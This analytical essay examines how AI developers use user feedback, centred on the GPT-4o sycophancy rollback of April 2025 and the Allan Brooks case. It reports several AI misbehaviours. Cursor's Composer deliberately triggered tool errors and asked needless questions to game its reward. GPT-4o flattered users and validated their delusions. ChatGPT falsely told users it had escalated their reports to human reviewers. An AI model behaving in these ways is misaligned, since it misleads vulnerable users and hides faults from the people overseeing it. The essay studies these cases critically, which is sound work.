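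A developer can train on user feedback and investigate at the same time. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company behind the coding tool Cursor does this with its Composer model. Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026. The company relies on what users do, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up message, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

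Composer soon learned ways to avoid bad scores. The company had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, for example by sending an invalid command to read a file. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

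The company fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. Their argument is reasonable for failures that users can see. But the company caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code and investigating why that rate was falling. If Composer had learned to hide a failing test, users might have kept its edits and not complained.

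A developer can check whether training has removed a fault or only hidden it. Suppose users complain that a chatbot claims to have read files it never opened. Before training on these complaints, the developer could prepare 500 test conversations with invented documents and use the logs to count how often the chatbot makes this false claim. The developer could then repeat the test on the new model. If complaints and false claims both fall by half, the training has probably worked. If only the complaints fall, the chatbot is misleading people as often as before, but fewer of them are noticing.

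## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on ratings. The updated model flattered people so heavily that many complained in public, and OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days. Before launch OpenAI had tested the new version's mathematics, coding, general usefulness and safety, but none of the tests it required measured sycophancy.

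### April 24 to May 2

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday, according to OpenAI, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, because this was faster than replacing the model. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

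The company published a short explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, and a much longer one on May 2.

Users had meanwhile posted many examples on social media. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes ChatGPT telling one user that "you just said something deep as hell without flinching", to which the user responded, "Oh God, please stop this". In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that when another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a case in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and advised the user to invest $30,000 in it.

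Some of these people were trying to provoke the model, so their screenshots show how extreme its responses could be, but not how common such responses were. The journalist Sharon Goldman had a more ordinary experience when she asked for feedback on an outline. ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) admits that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

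Other examples were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays one from Bloomberg in which the model wrote affirmations celebrating hunger. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, newer data, and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

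This is plausible, since a flattering answer can score higher than a candid one even when the user score has a fairly small weight. But OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no ablation, so nobody outside the company has seen the effect of removing only the ratings.

xAI ran that kind of experiment on Grok's instructions, but it only had to delete lines of text. OpenAI would have had to train a new version of GPT-4o for each combination of changes. With the three changes it named, that makes eight versions, counting the one with none of them. There may have been a cheaper option. OpenAI usually tests its adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had a version with the thumbs reward and nothing else new. A sycophancy test on that version would have been informative, and neither of the two posts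 mentions one.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the details. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Every thumbs rating in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the prompt. A user who asks about their own business plan wants to hear that it is excellent more than a paid annotator would.

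The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Goldman, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the wording from before and after the fix. The old version instructed ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". xAI later blamed a similar instruction, to match the tone of a thread, for some of Grok's behavior. OpenAI fixed the prompt before anything else, but didn't mention the old wording when it explained the cause. The company may have thought the wording unimportant, or the instruction may have predated the update.

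Hill and Valentino-DeVries, part of a team that interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, are more definite. They report that several teams examined the update and found that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe any experiment behind this finding.

According to their article, the version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was already sycophantic. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the sycophancy in March. The ratings more likely strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, which fits OpenAI's description of them as "amplifying" the shift.

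(*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 as the one OpenAI restored. The March version fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the "previous" one.)

### Were the ratings already in use?

OpenAI's two posts seem inconsistent about whether it had trained models on user ratings before the April update. On April 29 it wrote that it teaches its models "by incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", as if this were routine. On May 2 it wrote that the update had "introduced" a reward signal based on the same data. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the second post the same way.

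Both statements can be true if the ratings had previously affected training only indirectly. For example, staff could have used thumbs-downs to find bad answers and had people write better ones for the model to imitate. Lambert also thinks OpenAI's use of feedback data was "likely" indirect. The new step in April would then have been scoring the model's responses directly on what users were expected to like.

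The word "additional" in the May post supports this reading, though neither post describes the earlier practice. The April post could also be a loose description of the method OpenAI had just introduced. The May post is more specific, so it is the better guide to what changed.

### How user feedback got the update launched

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then compared those in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

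OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, among other things. A chatbot trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better. The result was therefore much weaker evidence of better answers than it would have been for a model trained without ratings. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but flattery can improve those too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got flattering answers were more willing to use the chatbot again.

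Choosing a winner this way can favor sycophancy even if nobody trains on ratings. When several candidates are equally clever and safe, the one that flatters most has a good chance of being the most popular. The March version may have become sycophantic this way, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would confirm it.

The warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

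Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard a different account from a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who said the team had found HH off. The reporters describe HH as too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. But they lead to different judgments of OpenAI, which either misread a vague unease or launched the model after its own specialists had identified the problem.

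OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert is somewhat sympathetic, since he estimates that the company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers tend to trust measurements over feelings. This explains the decision fairly well, but the good scores weren't really evidence against the testers' concerns, because OpenAI had no required test for what was bothering them.

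### What raised the alarm

OpenAI lists "user feedback" among the signals it monitored over the weekend of April 26 and 27. It doesn't specify whether this means ratings, conversation reports, support tickets or posts on social media.

The public complaints are easier to trace. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and complained right away. VentureBeat reported that Emmett Shear, who had once run OpenAI for 72 hours, was among the critics. Altman and his staff would have found these complaints hard to miss.

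Ratings had looked good in the A/B test shortly before, so a sudden collapse would be surprising, though possible. Users may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it within days, and OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the ratings could also have stayed high all weekend. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 1,000 of them (an invented share) had disliked the flattery enough to post about it, they would have written half a million posts, and the average rating would hardly have moved.

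Public complaints therefore probably did more than ratings to get the update withdrawn, but the record doesn't establish this. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the daily positivity rate for the old and new versions from April 24 to 28, along with the number of reports and tickets that mentioned flattery. Its two posts omit these figures, as well as how many people took part in the A/B test, how strongly they preferred the new version, and how much weight the thumbs reward had in training.

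OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the new behavior "on our radar".

These people weren't complaining, and any ratings they gave would presumably have counted in the model's favor. Somebody had to read the messages to see that something might be wrong. OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so it wasn't looking for such cases.

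The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update should not be blamed for most of this, because it was live for only a few days and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe such conversations throughout the spring and summer. The cases are better evidence about the versions that OpenAI kept, including the one it went back to.

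### The critics and OpenAI's defense

Several former OpenAI employees praised the company for explaining itself but were uneasy about what it disclosed. Lowe thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data in the reward at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was glad the company had plainly admitted that its launch process had no tests for sycophancy. He hoped it would now test for every goal in its Model Spec, which already included avoiding sycophancy.

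Adler doubted that tests would be enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler (2025) asks what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. He had also warned Goldman in a message that a developer who trains a model not to flatter might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The same danger applies to the false claims about reading files, since training can remove the complaints without fixing the fault.

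Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued that OpenAI had drawn too narrow a lesson. It had promised to test for sycophancy but not to stop rewarding the model for thumbs-ups, a practice he expected to cause other problems that nobody has a test for yet. He would use such ratings to assess a model but never to train it. He would also have given the expert testers something close to a veto, so that managers who wanted to launch would first have to find out what was bothering them. Shear wanted no reward signal from users because he expected a model trained on user metrics to learn to manipulate people.

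OpenAI says the signal "is often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This justifies using thumbs-downs more than it justifies using thumbs-ups. Lambert points out that people press thumbs-down in frustration, and has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. A developer could drop thumbs-ups from the reward and keep thumbs-downs. That would stop directly rewarding flattery, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem, because candid answers annoy people and would still get more thumbs-downs.

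OpenAI also proposed in its first post to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with compliments that users soon tire of, but it could make delusions worse. Some of the people in the Times investigation used ChatGPT for many hours every day, and by most measures of long-term satisfaction they would have looked like OpenAI's most satisfied users.

OpenAI still trains on users' reactions. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 launched that August with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response and when they switch to another model. The card doesn't make clear whether OpenAI still uses the thumbs reward.

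Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and rolled back the update only because of the reaction. He disagrees and blames a simple error in training and evaluation. He had talked to the people who shape chatbots' behavior at several companies, and found that keeping users hooked wasn't "remotely on their radar".

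The Times investigation, published six months later, makes this harder to accept in full. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI, and HH did well on it. Both accounts may be right, since the people training the model could have been trying to make it useful while the people choosing between versions looked at how often users came back.

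### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to add an opt-in "alpha" testing phase in some cases and to explain each update's known limitations. The best public evidence of whether it kept these promises is in its system cards, which describe how it tested its models.

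OpenAI made early progress on the first promise. It tested GPT-5 on a fixed set of conversations chosen because they might elicit sycophantic answers. GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest version of GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

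This is a large improvement, and the A/B figures suggest that it wasn't limited to prepared conversations. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the tests used a similar scoring method, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what the scorer detects, as Adler feared. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, so the card doesn't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

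OpenAI's later system cards have less information on sycophancy. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), from November, has no sycophancy score, although users complained after that release that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers forbidden content, images and mental health. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy either.

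OpenAI probably still measures sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported that in late May 2026 one of OpenAI's research leads announced a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant and listed sycophancy first among its improvements. The announcement gave no figure, so users in 2026 knew less about how much ChatGPT flattered people than users in August 2025 did.

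### Blocking a launch

OpenAI has widened the range of behavior it checks before a launch. In October 2025, it described work with more than 170 mental health experts and new sets of test conversations. By November, its standard pre-launch tests covered signs of delusion or mania and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

It is less clear what result would stop a release, because the system card for GPT-5.1 Instant gives no minimum score for release. The model did slightly worse than the previous version on the tests for mental health and emotional dependence, although it did better than the version from August. OpenAI launched it and promised to investigate.

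Something similar happened in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, simulated users try to draw the model into unsafe responses over a long conversation about self-harm. The share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3 percent with the previous default model to 9.9 percent with the new one. The test is deliberately hard and doesn't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but launched the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users.

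This looks a little like April 2025, when results from users also outweighed a warning. The important difference is that in 2025 OpenAI asked whether people liked the model, while in 2026 it counted how often the model responded badly, which is a much better measure. But bad responses are rare, so their frequency is difficult to measure with a small test. OpenAI itself had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars. Seeing no increase may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

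The clearest example of a test that could stop a model's use comes from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that Astra had to go through before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and an earlier security incident, not because of flattery.

### The alpha phase and the release notes

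OpenAI committed to an alpha phase only "in some cases". The GPT-5.1 card mentions A/B tests on users but no group that opted in to try the model early. OpenAI may have run such a phase without describing it there.

OpenAI has since improved its disclosure. It had said little about the April 2025 update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and Lambert complained that the new model didn't have its own name. In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI labels each version of the default model by month and reports where the new one is worse, including on gore and sexual content. Users can now learn quite a lot about an update from system cards, though not many read them.

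### When users ask for the flattery back

Complaints can also push a developer toward sycophancy. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and challenged delusions more often. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded partly by letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, as it had promised in April.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, came out the following month and had slightly worse results on emotional dependence. The timing doesn't prove that the goal caused the decline. But listening to complaints instead of ratings probably wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI to avoid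 its mistake in April.

OpenAI has since found a safer use for feedback. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 uses old conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. The new model answers the same prompts, and another model with web access checks the facts. User feedback only determines which prompts are tested, so being charming doesn't improve the chatbot's score. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on this test.

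The company could build the same kind of test for flattery from conversations in which users asked ChatGPT to stop flattering them. It would need another way to find conversations in which users enjoyed the flattery.

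## What users get back from a report

After users complained about GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model and published two explanations. Someone who reports misbehavior usually gets much less in response, and may get nothing.

Many apps briefly show a thank-you message after a user rates a response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain what they may do with the rated conversation, but they don't lead users to expect a reply. Anthropic and Google also unlink the feedback they review from users' accounts, so an engineer who later confirms that the chatbot lied would probably not know whom to tell.

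A conversation report can lead to a decision, at least for illegal content in the European Union, where the law requires one. OpenAI's public instructions don't make clear whether a user who reports the model for lying will hear anything more.

A support ticket is the most likely of the three to get a written reply, though the reply may come from software. The user can also write back if the company has misunderstood, as Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had to do repeatedly.

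### Three weeks with ChatGPT

According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), Brooks, who lives in Cobourg, Ontario, watched a video about pi with one of his three sons on May 6, 2025, about a week after OpenAI withdrew its April update. That night he asked ChatGPT about it. He said mathematics seemed to take "a 2D approach to a 4D world". Within 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

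Over the next few days, ChatGPT helped Brooks develop a theory in which numbers change over time, and named it "chronoarithmics". Brooks had not finished high school and was suspicious of ChatGPT's praise. ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy" when he asked whether he sounded delusional.

ChatGPT then claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On May 15 he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions, but almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through his curtains before going outside.

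Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which Brooks's lawyers filed in his later lawsuit, alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and spent over 300 hours with it in 21 days. He also consulted Google's Gemini. When he first described the theory to Gemini as a breakthrough, it replied that the theory would be a work of almost unprecedented genius. On May 24 he asked again in neutral, hypothetical terms, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He copied messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he had no doubt that the discovery was false. ChatGPT then admitted that it was.

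Until that evening, he'd had little reason to report anything.

### The report that ChatGPT invented

Brooks first tried to report ChatGPT through ChatGPT itself. When he wrote that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately, ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether that was true, it claimed that his distress had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission, and the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces long excerpts from Adler's analysis.

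A few hours later, Brooks asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT answered that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The complaint quotes a passage in which ChatGPT listed the categories of the supposed incident, including "False technical validation" and "Systemic misrepresentation". These described fairly accurately what it had done to him, which must have made the rest more believable.

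None of it had happened. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such ability, but he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added one. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). ChatGPT also cannot tell whether OpenAI's automated systems have flagged a conversation, as Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, so it was making up its account even if one of those systems did flag Brooks.

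Another user had received such a promise before Brooks. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published a complaint from a Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure, who had spent hours in early April 2025 writing with ChatGPT about illness and trauma. When the user asked ChatGPT to save the work, it claimed it had saved everything, had contacted human support, and was contacting them every hour. It later admitted it had contacted nobody. The user got back mostly blank documents and fragments.

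Brooks, at least, was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI himself. If he had believed ChatGPT, the company might never have heard from him.

### What OpenAI's support team replied

Brooks told OpenAI's support team that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described how ChatGPT had put the fate of the world in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact security agencies. He offered full transcripts and warned that other people might be less lucky.

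After some messages from an automated screener, one ChatGPT user received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about chatbot errors that encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic".

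This was poor advice for his situation, because a thumbs-down would let him mark only one message at a time. He could describe all three weeks of conversations, and what they had done to him, in a support ticket.

Eventually a support agent recognized what he was describing. According to the complaint, the agent wrote in an email that the case went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Milton quotes the same email and adds that the agent gave no surname.

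That acknowledgment was unusually frank, and probably the best response Brooks got to any of his reports. But neither the complaint nor Milton quotes any reply saying which safeguard had failed, whether anyone had read the transcripts, or what OpenAI would change.

OpenAI could have checked Brooks's account quickly, because it had helped develop and publish classifiers that look for signs of unhealthy validation in a chatbot's messages. Adler ran them on one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They marked about 86 percent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and 91 percent as affirming that Brooks was unique.

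These percentages are limited evidence because they come from a single conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. It's also hard to know how unusual they are without the rates for ordinary chats, since a chatbot that helps someone plan a birthday party may agree with every message too. Milton goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had everything it needed to prevent the crisis. But the classifiers would have been good enough for sorting support tickets. An agent who ran them on the transcripts could have seen that the problem was ChatGPT's conduct and not its settings.

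Adler also advised OpenAI to staff its support team with people trained for such cases, according to Wilkins' *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. This would have helped only if the ticket had reached them, and a screener that can't tell a report of psychological harm from a question about nicknames will keep the most serious tickets from trained staff.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks during long sessions. In a later statement to Milton, it called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". In the statements that Nolan and Milton quote, OpenAI responds to the delusion but not to the false escalation or the replies from support.

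### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, lists claims of defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and unfair competition on its case page, *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". According to Milton, Brooks wants damages, warning labels, an independent monitor and changes to ChatGPT's design. Milton doesn't list a demand that OpenAI answer users' reports.

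The complaint is more useful for its dated quotations than for some of its conclusions. For example, it quotes ChatGPT listing what Brooks had been through, such as skipping meals and calling security agencies. The list shows only that this information was in his chats, but the complaint argues that it shows OpenAI was aware of his situation. A few paragraphs later, the complaint says that ChatGPT's messages about alerting OpenAI were false. It also attributes findings on flattery and quarrels to OpenAI's "own research", apparently by mistake, since they closely match those of Cheng and colleagues.

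The support emails are much better evidence of what OpenAI knew. They show that the company had a detailed warning about the risk to other users when Brooks sent them. He wrote them after the delusion had ended, so they can't show that the company could have helped him in time.

On February 3, 2026, a judge grouped Brooks's case with eleven others in the San Francisco Superior Court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported the request to group them. The judge paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a judge to handle them together. OpenAI had not filed a defense to Brooks's claims when Milton's article appeared in March.

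Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* reports that the group later grew to 19 lawsuits. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. Brooks's allegations therefore remain unproven.

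Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reported another case, in which Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025.

### Writing to the government instead

Some people complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. WIRED counted 200 complaints about ChatGPT through August 2025, most of them about routine matters.

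The 93 complaints that Gizmodo obtained, covering about a year, were similarly mixed. Some complained that they couldn't cancel a subscription or that a fake ChatGPT website had cheated them. One person had followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding a puppy, and the dog got sick. Another had followed its instructions for cleaning a washing machine and burned their skin.

A few complaints were far more serious. In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. OpenAI's automated phone line would now refer her to the in-app reporting tool or the web form, neither of which suits a parent trying to stop an ongoing conversation.

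A user in Virginia had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, fearing assassination because of what ChatGPT had written. The user wanted contact from a human representative of OpenAI, a written acknowledgment of the harm, an investigation of the logs and financial compensation. The user also asked the company to treat the message "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report". The user seems to have written it for OpenAI, but it ended up in a government database.

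Customers of other developers had similar trouble. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a separate set of roughly 200 complaints about several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A Claude subscriber who paid $100 a month and kept losing access wrote that "repeated attempts to contact support have gone unanswered". In the FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), another person accused OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted and asked the agency to investigate.

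These people were unlikely to get an answer from the FTC either. The agency told FedScoop that it uses complaints to choose investigations and to inform consumers about fraud, but does not respond to each one. It would not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI company.

The complaints are weak evidence of how often users fail to reach a developer. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify them, and some of the people who complained about xAI had confused it with cryptocurrency services. It's also unclear from most of the published complaints whether the person had tried to contact the company first. But the complaints do show that some people with serious problems couldn't find a way to reach the company or got no reply.

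### Nobody publishes the number of reports

In a demand letter, the FTC asked OpenAI what consumer complaints it had received. The letter's questions are listed in *In the Matter of OPEN AI*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that had filed its own complaint about the company.

No major developer seems to publish how many reports of deception, sycophancy or unauthorized action it receives from users, or what it does with them. The closest figures are narrower, such as the share of BlenderBot 3's messages that users flagged in 2022, or the roughly 100 issues a day that OpenAI's engineers sorted while investigating Codex.

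OpenAI has published estimates of how many users may be in distress. According to the Brooks complaint, it estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users showed signs of a mental health emergency such as mania or psychosis, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are useful for describing users' condition, but they don't show how many people complained about ChatGPT or how often it made someone worse.

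Companies also choose which figures to release. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites Adler's warning that they tend to publish findings that make them look good. Publishing the number of reports regularly would leave them less room to be selective.

The number of reports alone could mislead people too. A company that added "Said it did something it had not done" to its menu would probably receive more reports of deception the next month, even if its model had improved, and would look worse than a competitor without that option. Publishing what happened to the reports would largely solve this. In a hypothetical example, a developer might announce that it received 4,000 reports of false claims about completed work in three months, staff read 900, engineers reproduced 60 distinct faults, and the company corrected 45. Readers could then see whether reporting accomplished anything,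 whatever the total.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the clearest right to a reply. Article 16 requires hosting services, which store information provided by their users, to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If the sender gives contact details, the company must confirm without undue delay that it received the report. It must later tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and disclose any automation used to make it.

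It's uncertain whether this covers private chats. Article 16 isn't limited to public material, but the law defines hosting as storing information that users provide and ask the service to store. A shared link or a customized GPT fits this definition fairly well. Uploaded files in a private chat might fit too, but the model's replies come from the company's own system. Lawmakers adopted the text in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and it doesn't mention chatbots. OpenAI's web form is better suited to shared content because it asks for a web address.

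The answer would make little difference for most misbehavior, because Article 16 covers only illegal content. If Brooks had lived in Lyon, flattering him about his mathematics would not have been obviously illegal. Falsely telling him that the company was reviewing his case might have broken consumer law, but he would have had to make that argument himself on a form meant for reporting unlawful posts.

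Article 12 might have been more useful to him. It requires online intermediaries, including hosting services, to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, and it isn't limited to illegal content. However, it doesn't require the company to investigate a complaint or explain what it found, and it is again unclear how far the law applies to a chatbot.

The Digital Services Act also requires all but small companies to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive under Article 16, sorted by type of illegal content, and on the action they took. Users would need similar figures for AI misbehavior, but the Act doesn't require companies to count reports of deception by a model.

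China's rule is broader as written. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to offer convenient ways to complain, publish their complaint process and response times, handle complaints promptly, and report back on the result. The article does not limit complaints to illegal content, so a user could reasonably cite it in a complaint about a chatbot that lied.

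The Chinese measures are much more specific about how providers must handle illegal content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers such content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model, and inform the authorities. A provider must answer a complaint about flattery, but the measures do not specify any similar repair.

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, imposes the narrowest duty. Since early 2024, its policy on AI-generated content has required apps that produce it to let users flag offensive material without leaving the app. Developers are supposed to use these reports to improve their filtering and moderation. The policy does not require them to reply, and the flagging requirement covers only offensive material, which would not include an agent's polite lie about deleting a folder.

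### Should companies answer every report?

The simplest argument against individual replies is volume. In the earlier invented example, a developer received 50,000 thumbs-downs a day. If employees spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 500 people working full-time to answer them. Most of the replies would be worthless, because many users who dislike a poem don't want a reply about it.

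The company would need fewer people if it replied personally only to written reports of serious harm. If there were 100 a day and each took half an hour, six or seven people could answer them all. Some users would exaggerate to reach a person, which would raise the number of reports, but the cost would still be small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Brooks's messages would have qualified for a personal reply on any reasonable reading.

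A personal reply can also improve the report. Users often don't know which evidence matters, and an engineer who can ask for the log or the original instructions may be able to reproduce a fault that the user described only vaguely. Brooks offered his transcripts in his first message, so OpenAI only had to accept them.

Privacy is a better objection to answering ratings. To write back, the company must know whose feedback it is reading, which conflicts with unlinking feedback from accounts. The company could instead show the user a random receipt number after a report and store that number with the unlinked conversation. A month later, the user could enter the number on a web page and see "read by a person" or "fault corrected". The company wouldn't need a record of who held the number. The page should not display any of the conversation, in case someone else finds the receipt.

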